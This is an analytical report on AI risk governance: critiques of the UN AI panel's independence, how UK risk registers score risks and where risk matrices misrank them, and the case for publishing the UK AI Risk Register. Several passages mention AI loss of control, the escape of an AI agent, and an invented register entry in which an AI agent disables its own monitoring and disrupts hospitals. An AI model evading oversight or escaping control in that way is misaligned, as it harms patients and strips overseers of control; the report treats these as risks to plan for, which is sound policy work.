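The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, called the panel redundant because UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the same ground. The panel replies in its FAQ that it fills a gap "no existing body currently addresses", as the first global scientific body devoted entirely to AI. That claim is fair within the UN, since neither agency had a mandate for regular scientific assessments of AI, and staff from both now help the panel as rapporteurs. The claim is much less convincing outside the UN, because the International AI Safety Report had already appeared three times.

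The foundation objects more fundamentally to the report's neutrality. It described the report as a "citation collage" that documents the concentration of wealth and computing power but avoids the question of who owns them. It wants the panel to name the business model of large technology companies as its central finding. The report does discuss concentrated ownership, and lists "who owns the stack" among questions for further study. If the panel called for limits on these companies, as the foundation does, it would break its mandate to avoid prescribing policy. The foundation's objection is therefore mostly to that mandate, which the General Assembly wrote.

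#### Independence

The most detailed criticism came a week after the report's release. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, did not accuse any member of bias. They argued that the panel had given the public no means of checking. The report names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with its roots in technology wealth. But it does not state how much each gave or on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. (Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

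The panel replies that members disclose their interests, serve in a personal capacity, and publish findings that the UN neither reviews nor approves. This partly answers the concern about political interference but not the one about money, because the disclosures go to the UN and outsiders cannot see them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN could do the same for the panel's 40 members at little cost.

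The question became more pressing in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Published declarations would have let readers judge the allegation for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report prioritizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk in a way that mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. The report's contents only partly support this objection. Two of its eight general findings are mainly about the growing abilities of advanced AI, while most of the others concern inequality, human rights, public information and the conditions that make AI useful. But the panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its subjects, so it cannot easily refute the objection.

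The first thematic brief revived the argument. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, questioned why the panel had chosen the Hugging Face break-in and treated it primarily as a failure of the AI models rather than of corporate oversight. In its press release, the panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity had been neglected but called the way companies train AI agents the graver concern. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Courts can already hold a company liable for negligence, while nobody yet has a reliable way to train agents that always obey safety instructions.

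Their July article proposed remedies including a published method for reaching conclusions, open disclosure of disagreement, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor controls. It also called for a firm separation between the panel's scientific work and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat and has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to give the office that role. The panel can adopt the first two remedies itself before May 2027, but the changes to funding and the secretariat depend on the UN and its member states.

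## What a risk register entry contains and how risks are scored

Neither international report scores its risks, so an official deciding which risk to deal with first needs a register. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026 for departments that buy, build or run AI systems, is a good public template. It includes guidance, questions that help teams find risks, a workbook for recording them and a dashboard for summarising them. The toolkit is meant for single projects, while the government's National Risk Register scores national emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks.

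### One entry, field by field

The entry below is an invented example for a department that uses an AI model to sort letters from benefit claimants by urgency. Most of its fields follow the toolkit, but the reasonable worst-case scenario and the confidence rating come from the National Risk Register.

| Field | What officials record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What could set off the event | The supplier updates the model, and the new version misreads handwriting |
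| Event | What would go wrong | The system marks urgent letters as routine |
| Consequence | The harm that would follow | Claimants wait weeks for money, and the department pays compensation |
| Reasonable worst-case scenario | A severe but plausible version of the risk | Nobody notices for four weeks, and the cost reaches £300,000 |
| Likelihood | The chance of that scenario without controls | 25% in a year (score 3) |
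| Impact | The harm in that scenario | £300,000 (score 4) |
| Confidence | How good the evidence for the scores is | Low, because the system is three months old |
| Existing controls | What already reduces the risk | Staff reread one letter in fifty |
| Remaining risk | The risk after those controls | 10% in a year (score 2), so the total falls from 12 to 8 |
| Planned response | What else the department will do | Test each new version on old letters before using it |
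| Owner | The person who must act | The head of correspondence |
| Review date | When the owner will score the risk again | Every three months, and after each update |

An entry that separates the cause, the event and the consequence helps officials find more ways to respond than one headed "AI errors" with no further detail. The department could test new versions of the model, reread more letters, or set up emergency payments for people who have waited too long.

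The scores refer to the reasonable worst-case scenario. In the example, 25% is the chance of a four-week failure that costs £300,000, not the chance that the model will misread at least one letter, which is close to 100%. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explained that every national risk needs such a scenario because the government might otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

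The toolkit lists four responses to a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it to somebody else or accept it. Its examples of transfer include telling users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk and must check it themselves. This may shift the blame for an error, but it makes the error less likely only if users do check.

The review date matters more for AI than for most software. The UK government points out that an AI system has no "final version" and suggests reassessing the risks after model updates and after each test release. A department that rents a model may not know when the model has changed, so the contract should probably require the supplier to give notice.

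The toolkit also encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service and a central AI risk team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The logs would help the team decide which risks to trace to their causes and which responses to develop. They could also show that several departments depend on the same model, which no department could see from its own log. However, sharing is voluntary, and departments have less reason to share logs that would embarrass them.

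### The scoring bands

Teams that use the toolkit score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. They compare the result with their department's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The impact scale covers many kinds of harm, including staff turnover, complaints and bad publicity. This table shows two of the simplest measures.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Time out of service |
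|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

The likelihood scale has no time period, so two teams that agree on how likely a failure is could still give it very different scores. A 4% chance of failure each month scores 1, but it is equivalent to about a 39% chance over a year, which scores 3.

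For the National Risk Register, officials estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once in five years, or in two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, which change faster. The likelihood bands below come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the examples of impact come from the government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
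|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.)

Officials score seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine the scores into one figure. For malicious risks, they estimate likelihood from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They plot each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Lines extending from each point show the uncertainty in its position. The uncertainty rating reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside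 events that could change the scores.

Malicious risks are scored over two years and accidents over five, which makes malicious risks look less likely than equally likely accidents. A 4% chance over two years scores 3. At the same rate, the chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which scores 4.

The toolkit and the national register also use the same numbers for very different amounts of harm. A loss of £2 million scores 5, or "catastrophic", in the toolkit, while "catastrophic" economic damage in the national register starts at tens of billions of pounds. The difference is reasonable given their separate purposes, but a central team cannot simply add departments' scores to a national list.

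### When the matrix gets the order wrong

Bands lose information and sometimes reverse the order of two risks. A simple check is to calculate the expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The two risks below are invented.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4% | 6% |
| Loss | £500 million | £150 million |
| Expected loss | £20 million | £9 million |
| National register: likelihood, impact | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
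| Toolkit score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Risk A has more than twice the expected loss of risk B, but both scales rank B higher. B's probability is only slightly higher than A's, but the two fall on either side of a boundary at 5%, so B gets a higher likelihood score. A's much larger loss doesn't raise its score because both losses fall within the same impact band. Ranking B higher is a worse mistake if the scores guide government spending, since most governments would pay extra to avoid one very large loss.

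Multiplying the scores can distort comparisons between risks even more. Suppose a third risk has a 90% chance of costing £5,000. It scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, so its total is 5, the same as risk A's. But its expected loss is £4,500, compared with £20 million for risk A.

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that errors like these are built into risk matrices. He calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs fall in the same cell. Others fall in different cells, but which risk is greater depends on where each one sits within its band.

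Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than picking at random when the more probable risks are less severe. Risks A and B follow this pattern, and AI risks often seem to as well. For example, an AI system seems more likely to invent a book title than to help someone make a biological weapon, but the invented title would do far less harm.

Another of Cox's results is a particular problem for extreme risks. He proved that if every risk with the top rating must be larger than every risk with the bottom rating, no cell in the lowest likelihood band can have the top rating, because that band includes probabilities close to zero. Similarly, the toolkit's arithmetic gives a risk with a probability below 5% a score of at most 5 out of 25, however many people it might kill.

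The open-ended top band also hides differences in severity. In the national register, an accident that killed 1,001 people and a pandemic that killed half a million would both score 5 for deaths, as would human extinction if officials scored it.

Ranking risks correctly by expected loss is not enough to decide how to spend money, because some risks cost more to reduce than others. If risk A has an expected loss of £20 million and the government can eliminate it for £15 million, it would gain £5 million on average by doing so. If risk B has an expected loss of £9 million and costs £1 million to eliminate, the average gain would be £8 million. The government should eliminate both if it can afford to, but with only £15 million it should choose B, even though B is the smaller risk.

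### Why AI risks are harder to score

#### Little history to learn from

Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river records. The UK government acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data, and recommends combining the available data with model tests, expert judgement and user trials. These methods work fairly well for common errors. A test might show that a model misreads 2% of letters, but officials would still have to guess how often such errors would go unnoticed for four weeks.

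Records of smaller failures would help with scoring. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) recommended systematically collecting and sharing analyses of AI incidents. Three years later, ministers were still considering how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The announcement also warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Past emergencies may therefore be a poor guide to the impact score as well as the likelihood.

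#### Adversaries who adapt

Unlike floods, attackers look for the weakest defences, so protecting one target can make an attack on another more likely. If a government protects its banks well, criminals may turn to hospitals, and the existing likelihood score for hospitals would then be too low. In a second paper from 2008, on terrorism, Cox argued that analysts should model how attackers pursue their goals instead of giving each attack a fixed probability.

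AI makes risk scores go out of date faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. In the national register's terms, attackers' capability would rise while their intent stayed much the same, so officials would need to rescore many cyber risks at once.

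#### Shared causes

Registers list risks separately, but many AI risks have the same cause. Suppose ten departments use the same model, and each records a 1% chance of a failure that would lose it £10 million. The expected loss across all ten is £1 million whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen together is practically zero. If one flaw in the model would cause them all, there is a 1% chance of losing £100 million at once. Each department's risk would score 5 under the toolkit, and so would the combined loss.

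The government added "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 National Risk Register as a separate risk after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world in July 2024. Listing the failure of a widely used AI model as a separate risk would also be sensible, and officials need not wait for one to happen.

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it separately from the emergencies that the register scores. According to the 2025 edition, probability-based assessment works less well for chronic risks because they are systemic and long-lasting. Departments must still show how AI could worsen the scored emergencies, for example by making cyberattacks easier to launch. Separate assessment seems right for gradual effects such as dependence on chatbots, but it is less suitable for the escape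 of an AI agent, which could be as sudden as a power cut.

#### Estimates that span several bands

For the least understood risks, experts may only be able to give a very wide range. Suppose they put the chance of an AI disaster that would cost £10 billion at between 0.01% and 10% over five years. (These figures are also invented.) The range covers four of the national register's five likelihood bands, and the expected loss could be anywhere from £1 million to £1 billion.

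An official who needs one number has several defensible ways to choose it.

| Estimate used | Probability | Likelihood score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.01% | 1 | £1 million |
| Midpoint in multiples (about 32 times the bottom, and a 32nd of the top) | 0.3% | 2 | £32 million |
| Average, if each tenfold step is equally likely | 1.4% | 3 | £145 million |
| Average, if every value in the range is equally likely | Just over 5% | 4 | £500 million |
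| Top of the range | 10% | 4 | £1 billion |

The three methods in the middle of the table start from the same evidence but give three different scores, so the choice of method determines whether the risk ranks near the top or the bottom of the matrix. A reader who saw only the final score wouldn't know that anyone had made this choice. The toolkit's wider bands don't solve the problem, because they would give most of this range a 1, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

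### Remedies and their costs

#### Recording ranges

The simplest remedy is to record a low, a central and a high estimate for each risk, so that ministers can see which scores are firm and which are mostly guesswork. But the ranges overlap, so many risks no longer have a clear order. Officials could rank risks by their high estimates, but this would favour the risks they understood least, and a department that wanted more money would have a reason to keep its estimates vague.

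#### Using several scenarios

In its material on fire risk, the Victorian Government in Australia defines risk as the likelihood of loss across the whole range of possible events. A register can approximate this by scoring several scenarios. Suppose an AI failure has a 10% chance of costing £100 million, a 1% chance of costing £2 billion and a 0.1% chance of costing £50 billion. The expected losses are £10 million, £20 million and £50 million, or £80 million in total. An official who scored only the middle scenario would leave out three quarters of the expected loss.

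The pandemic entry shows the danger of relying on one scenario. Before 2023, the national register's worst-case pandemic was an illness resembling influenza. Officials assumed that plans for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. They have since made the scenario more general and begun to assess impacts using more varied scenarios. The register also has separate entries for coastal, river and surface water flooding.

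Each additional scenario needs its own estimates, and the rarest scenario may contribute most to the total but have the least evidence behind it. Using three scenarios is probably worthwhile for a few dozen national risks but excessive for a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

#### Structured expert elicitation

In structured elicitation, each expert first estimates a probability alone, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and a facilitator combines the results. Some facilitators also ask test questions with known answers and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

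The national register already uses panels of outside experts to challenge its assessments. But these panels review what departments have submitted, and people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. Asking experts for their own estimates before they see the departments' numbers would avoid this, but it would take more time. Experts who do well on the test questions may also be less accurate about unprecedented events.

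The results can be useful for ranking even if they are imprecise. For example, the experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot survey disagreed, but both groups' median estimates would fall in the national register's 5–25% band.

#### Scoring vulnerability

Officials could also score how badly prepared the country is instead of estimating likelihood. For example, they can test whether a hospital could work for a week without its AI systems, even if nobody knows how likely it is to have to do so. In a related approach, Janjeva and colleagues looked for policies that would reduce many AI risks, including some unforeseen ones, and deliberately did not quantify or compare the risks.

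This approach also works better for shared causes, because a backup system helps regardless of what caused the failure. Planners apply the same idea in the national register when they prepare for common consequences such as mass casualties or loss of power.

Without some estimate of likelihood, a minister cannot use vulnerability scores to decide which weakness to fix first, because a country is vulnerable to almost everything if somebody imagines a bad enough attack. The scores are most useful where likelihood is close to unknowable and the remedy is cheap or helps with several risks, but they are a poor basis for spending billions on a single danger.

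### The case for a rough ranking

The best defence of the matrix is that it helps many organisations plan together. The UK government argues that standard scales let emergency planners and businesses compare threats and set priorities. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency planning partnership, uses the national register's information and scores wherever possible "for ease of alignment". The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) also applies the method to health planning. It describes a worst-case scenario for each hazard and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

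A fire service, a hospital and a council that share a ranked list of risks can train for the same emergencies, even if the list is slightly out of order. They would be less well prepared if each spent a year improving its own estimates and reached a different order. Scoring also makes a department write down a scenario and defend it, and outsiders can then challenge it. For the 2026 edition, officials raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5 because they concluded after further analysis that the effects on essential services would be much worse than they had thought.

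If the scores in the national scenario are wrong, every local plan that copies them will be wrong in the same way, and nobody will have an independent estimate to compare them with.

This defence is convincing for deciding who should meet and what they should rehearse, but it does not justify using the scores to divide a budget, where ranking risks in the wrong order would waste money. A sensible compromise is to use the matrix for a first sort and then estimate losses in pounds, with ranges, for the highest-scoring risks. Officials should also estimate losses for every risk with the maximum impact score, however unlikely it seems, because the matrix is most likely to rank those risks too low.

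## Government AI risk registers and who can see them

The UK government appears never to have published any of its AI Risk Register, although the department in charge said in early 2024 that publication would begin that spring. The register's risk scores are not public, unlike the government's scores for floods and pandemics. The United States, the European Union and China all have public lists of AI risks, but none of these lists gives each risk an official score or assigns it to a government department.

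### The UK AI Risk Register

#### The promise to publish

The Central AI Risk Function keeps the register. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up the team in autumn 2023 and staffed it with specialists in risk, regulation, data science, engineering, economics and law. In February 2024 the department promised to consult that year on whether the register covered the full range of risks. It also gave the team the job of evaluating whether measures taken by the government and regulators were working.

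Soon afterwards, an MP asked how many risks were on the register. The department gave no number in its answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, but confirmed that the government had committed to publishing the register and wrote that this would "commence from Spring 2024".

A general election in July brought in a new government. In September an MP asked whether ministers planned to introduce an AI risk register, and Clark replied that one had existed since the previous year. In December a member of the House of Lords asked almost the same question. Lord Vallance, the minister who replied, said the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, but gave no date. Parliament is supposed to hold the government to account for this work, but some of its members apparently did not know the register existed.

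The fullest recent description of the UK government's AI Risk Register came in February 2026, when an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to that, but said the AI Risk Register covers "the full spectrum" of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say how many of these scenarios it contains, how likely officials think they are, or who would respond to them.

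It is also no longer clear which department keeps the register. In September 2026, the government's toolkit for departments still placed the team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Five weeks later, the government published the AI minister's speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), under the name of a different department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ministers do not seem to have announced whether the team has moved.

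#### How a risk reaches an owner

Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, said in February 2024 that the central team assesses each risk, monitors those on the register, and identifies who in government should be responsible for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology handles responses that cut across several departments. For other responses, it works with departments and regulators on what they can do within their own remits.

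Many UK regulators decide independently of ministers, so the central team can record that a regulator should act but probably cannot make it do so. Bhatti's example of a regulator already taking action was the Competition and Markets Authority's review of general-purpose AI models. The authority launched that review in May 2023, months before the central team existed, so the register cannot have prompted it. Ministers do not seem to have given a public example of a risk that the team listed, assigned to an owner and then reduced.

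The government has asked regulators to be more open about AI risks than it is itself. In February 2024 it told more than a dozen of them, including Ofcom and the Bank of England, to publish an analysis of the AI risks in their sectors by the end of April. It wanted the public to have "full visibility" of how regulators were applying its AI principles.

### AI in the national risk documents

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. AI first appeared in the register in August 2023 (Tech Monitor, 2023). Officials classed it as a chronic risk, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*, but also described its effects as "spanning chronic and acute". Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it.

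In the 2025 edition, the UK government gave all the chronic risks together just two pages, and AI had no score of its own.

Jones, by then a senior minister, presented the next edition to Parliament in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, which it linked to the rapid spread of AI. It did not name the failure or escape of an AI system among the new risks.

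Muncaster (2026) reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* that officials put the likelihood of each of the new cyberattacks at 5–25% and the impact at "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. They were less specific about a widespread digital outage, giving a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. If the government can publish such a wide range for an outage, uncertainty alone is a poor reason not to publish one for AI.

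The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has the longest account of AI in these national risk documents. It covers 26 long-term risks and has four pages on AI. Officials describe biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, lower tax revenue, growing demand for energy and the possibility that AI could help people design biological weapons. They list "example mitigations", such as the work of the AI Security Institute, but warn that these may not represent current policy. They give no scores, name no owner and do not mention loss of control, although Jarvis said that the AI Risk Register includes it.

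### Whether listing a risk leads to preparation

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry provides the best evidence on what happens after a government lists a risk. Its first report, published in July 2024, examined the years before the pandemic. Officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the country's most serious risks for more than a decade, and outside experts had rated the UK as one of the best-prepared countries. The Inquiry concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that its plans would have been inadequate even for an influenza pandemic on that scale.

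The government had also listed the risk of a new infectious disease. In the 2017 National Risk Register, the worst case was up to 100 deaths, compared with up to 750,000 for pandemic influenza. Covid-19 was roughly the kind of disease listed, and more than 200,000 people in the UK died with it, about two thousand times the register's worst case.

The Inquiry criticised the method as well as the number, finding that officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario. They had not properly considered how one emergency sets off others, or how a pandemic would affect people who were already vulnerable. They had planned more for coping with the effects of a disease than for stopping its spread, and the link between their assessments and their plans was weak.

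In October 2016 the UK government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, it had completed eight of them, partly because ministers had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal.

An inquiry into a disaster is weak evidence about risk registers in general, because nobody holds an inquiry into an emergency that good planning prevented. But it shows that a country can be badly prepared even for a risk that has a high ranking, an owner and a plan.

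The government has since tried to link its risk assessments more closely to action. It set up a single ministerial committee for resilience in July 2024, and the Cabinet Office and lead departments have changed how they manage each "catastrophic" risk, according to an update from the UK Government. AI might not get this attention because it is a chronic risk with no impact score, so it cannot be rated catastrophic.

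Loss of control is an early test of whether listing an AI risk leads to preparation. Loss-of-control scenarios were on the AI Risk Register by February 2026. In September, Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including at least one that the government's AI Security Institute had reported (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In October, the Cabinet Office announced "new work" to prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, and said it would explore whether planned cybersecurity law should do more to protect essential services from loss of control. Officials may have done earlier work in private, but judging by the public record, the incidents seem to have prompted more preparation than the register did.

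### The case for publishing the register

#### Scrutiny

People can ask for changes to a risk register when it is public. In April 2026, four MPs wrote to the responsible minister and the chairs of two parliamentary committees, asking them to add to the National Risk Register the risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty", broadly its dependence on foreign technology. Berry (2026) published their letter in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*. Nobody outside government could write a similar letter about the AI Risk Register, because they don't know what is already on it.

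MPs also have a more basic reason to want to see the scores. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee wants ministers to make those decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Scores would help, because when officials rate a risk as severe and then do nothing about it, the government has in practice accepted that risk.

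#### Outside expertise

Outsiders can also correct mistakes, but only in documents they can see. The Chronic Risks Analysis, which is public, contains a possible mistake. It says that the computing power used to train AI models is doubling every three to four months, citing a 2023 review. That would mean growth by a factor of 8 to 16 a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, which means doubling every five to six months. The two figures may not cover the same models, but the difference is large enough to affect any plan based on them.

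#### Preparation by firms and local bodies

Companies, hospitals and councils run many of the systems that an AI failure would disrupt. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and some other local bodies to assess the risk of emergencies in their areas. They can use the national register's scenarios to assess flood risk, but they have no official scenarios for AI.

This benefit may be limited. The BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for emerging threats. In the BCI's research, 3.4% of respondents named pandemics or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the UK government ranks a pandemic among the most severe risks it faces.

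Publishers of risk information do not always find out whether it helps. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency runs a free online index of disaster risk for every community in the country. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agency does not collect feedback on whether the index is useful for planning and does not help emergency managers apply it.

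### The case against publishing it

#### Security

A full register could help an attacker. Suppose an entry recorded that forty hospitals used the same AI model to schedule operations and that none had a backup. A criminal group could use that information immediately, while the hospitals might need a year to fix the problem.

This is a good reason to keep such details private, but not the whole register. The 2026 National Risk Register includes a scenario for an attack on "one or more" data centres, in which recovery takes days or weeks and restoring the information could take years. The published scenario helps planners without telling an attacker where to start. Many AI risks involve no attacker, and publishing an entry on job losses or biased decisions seems unlikely to endanger national security.

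The UK government said in its 2023 National Risk Register that it had left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. If officials applied the same rule to the AI Risk Register, they would have to justify each omission.

#### Alarm

Ministers may also fear headlines that treat a worst-case scenario as a forecast. The Cabinet Office tries to prevent this by describing the National Risk Register as a planning tool, not a prediction. Successive governments have published the register since 2008. It has included scenarios with hundreds of thousands of deaths, but there is little sign that it has caused panic. The BCI figures suggest that too little attention is the more common problem.

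AI could be different, since the public has less experience of it than of floods. But people can already read warnings of human extinction from leading AI researchers, and an official scenario with a likelihood and a plan might well be less frightening than those warnings.

#### Candour

Officials may write more bluntly when they know that only colleagues will read a risk register. They might write in a private register that a department has no plan and nobody working on one, but in a published version they would probably describe the department as "developing its approach".

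British ministers have used this argument before. In 2012 an information tribunal ordered the Department of Health to release its register of risks from a planned reorganisation of the National Health Service. Ministers vetoed the release, arguing that officials needed to be able to record risks frankly.

The concern is reasonable, and if the government could have only one register, an honest private one would be better than a bland public one. But secrecy does not guarantee honesty. Officials also have reasons to reassure their own ministers, and colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to question it. The full national assessment was classified before 2020, and the people who could read it still did not correct its scenario for a new disease, which was too small.

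### Ways to share part of it

The UK government could keep the full register private and publish a shorter version. It has done this for national emergencies since 2008 through the National Risk Register, and in 2021 a House of Lords committee urged it to publish as much of the classified assessment as it safely could. A more recent precedent is the UK Health Security Agency's Health Security Risk Assessment, which gives more detail on health threats than the National Risk Register does.

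An AI version could separate each entry into public and private parts. The entry below is invented.

| Part of the entry | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI agent disables its own monitoring and disrupts hospital services for three days | The product and the hospitals that use it |
| Scores | Likelihood of 1–5% over five years, moderate impact | The intelligence and test results behind the scores |
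| Owner | The health department | The officials in charge |
| Response | Hospitals practise working without the system | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
| Review | Date of the last review | Disagreements between departments |

Naming the department should not be controversial, because the government already publishes a list of which department leads on most kinds of emergency.

For the most sensitive risks, officials could publish only a title, as they have already done for one of the 26 risks in the Chronic Risks Analysis. The analysis lists the use of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, but has no entry for it, only a note that the analysis of this risk is under review. Readers at least know that the government considers it a risk, and can ask when the analysis will appear.

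Another option is to let a few outsiders with security clearance read the full register. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already examines classified material. A small panel of AI researchers, economists and emergency planners could review the register every year and publish a page on whether the scores seemed reasonable and the risk owners were doing their jobs. This would bring in expertise without exposing weak points. However, the public would have to trust the panel, and many of the best-qualified researchers work or have worked for AI companies.

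The easiest step would be to publish a few statistics, such as how many risks are on the register, how many have an owner, and how many are overdue for review. These would not help an attacker, and Parliament could use them to decide what to ask about next, for example if a third of the risks had no owner.

I think a public version of the register together with these statistics would be better than a review panel alone, because a panel's assurance that the register is good would not enable firms and councils to prepare. A panel would still be useful for the entries that must stay private.

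### Official lists in other countries

#### The United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in July 2024. It supplements the institute's general guidance on managing AI risk and describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The list includes false statements that sound confident, help with making weapons, loss of privacy, harmful bias and damage to the environment, but it does not include loss of control.

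NIST's profile suggests more than 200 actions for managing the risks, such as testing a model before release, and indicates which kinds of people in an organisation might carry them out. It does not score or rank the risks, and companies can choose whether to use it. President Biden had ordered NIST to write the profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile remained available. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guidance.

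#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a much shorter list. Developers of the most capable models must always consider four "systemic" risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they work out how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity. They then compare the result with limits they set in advance, and must assign responsibility for the risk to particular people in the company.

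The EU system produces risk assessments and risk owners, but companies supply both. They send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders face some of the same limits on access as with the UK register.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they have signed. Those that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

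#### China

A Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers a wider range of risks than the EU code. Some risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed training data, and others from how people use it, such as fraud and job losses. The second version also warns that AI could escape human control.

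The framework matches types of risk with technical and regulatory responses, and advises developers, service providers and users. The second version also describes how organisations can grade risks on five levels, according to where they use the AI system, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The committee did not publish a grade for every risk on its list. The framework is guidance, and China's binding rules are in separate laws and regulations, such as its 2023 measures on generative AI services.

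#### Scores, owners and legal force

| List | Scores | Owners | Legal force | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Risk Register | Not known | Departments and other public bodies, not named publicly | None known | No |
| UK National Risk Register | Yes, but none for AI itself in 2025 | Lead departments, in a separate list | None, though local bodies must by law assess emergencies | Yes |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | No | No | None | Yes |
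| US generative AI profile | No | No, only suggested roles | None | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Companies make their own estimates | Staff whom each company chooses | Voluntary code, backed by binding duties in the AI Act | The list is, but companies' full reports are not |
| China's framework | A grading method only | No, only advice for each group | None | Yes |

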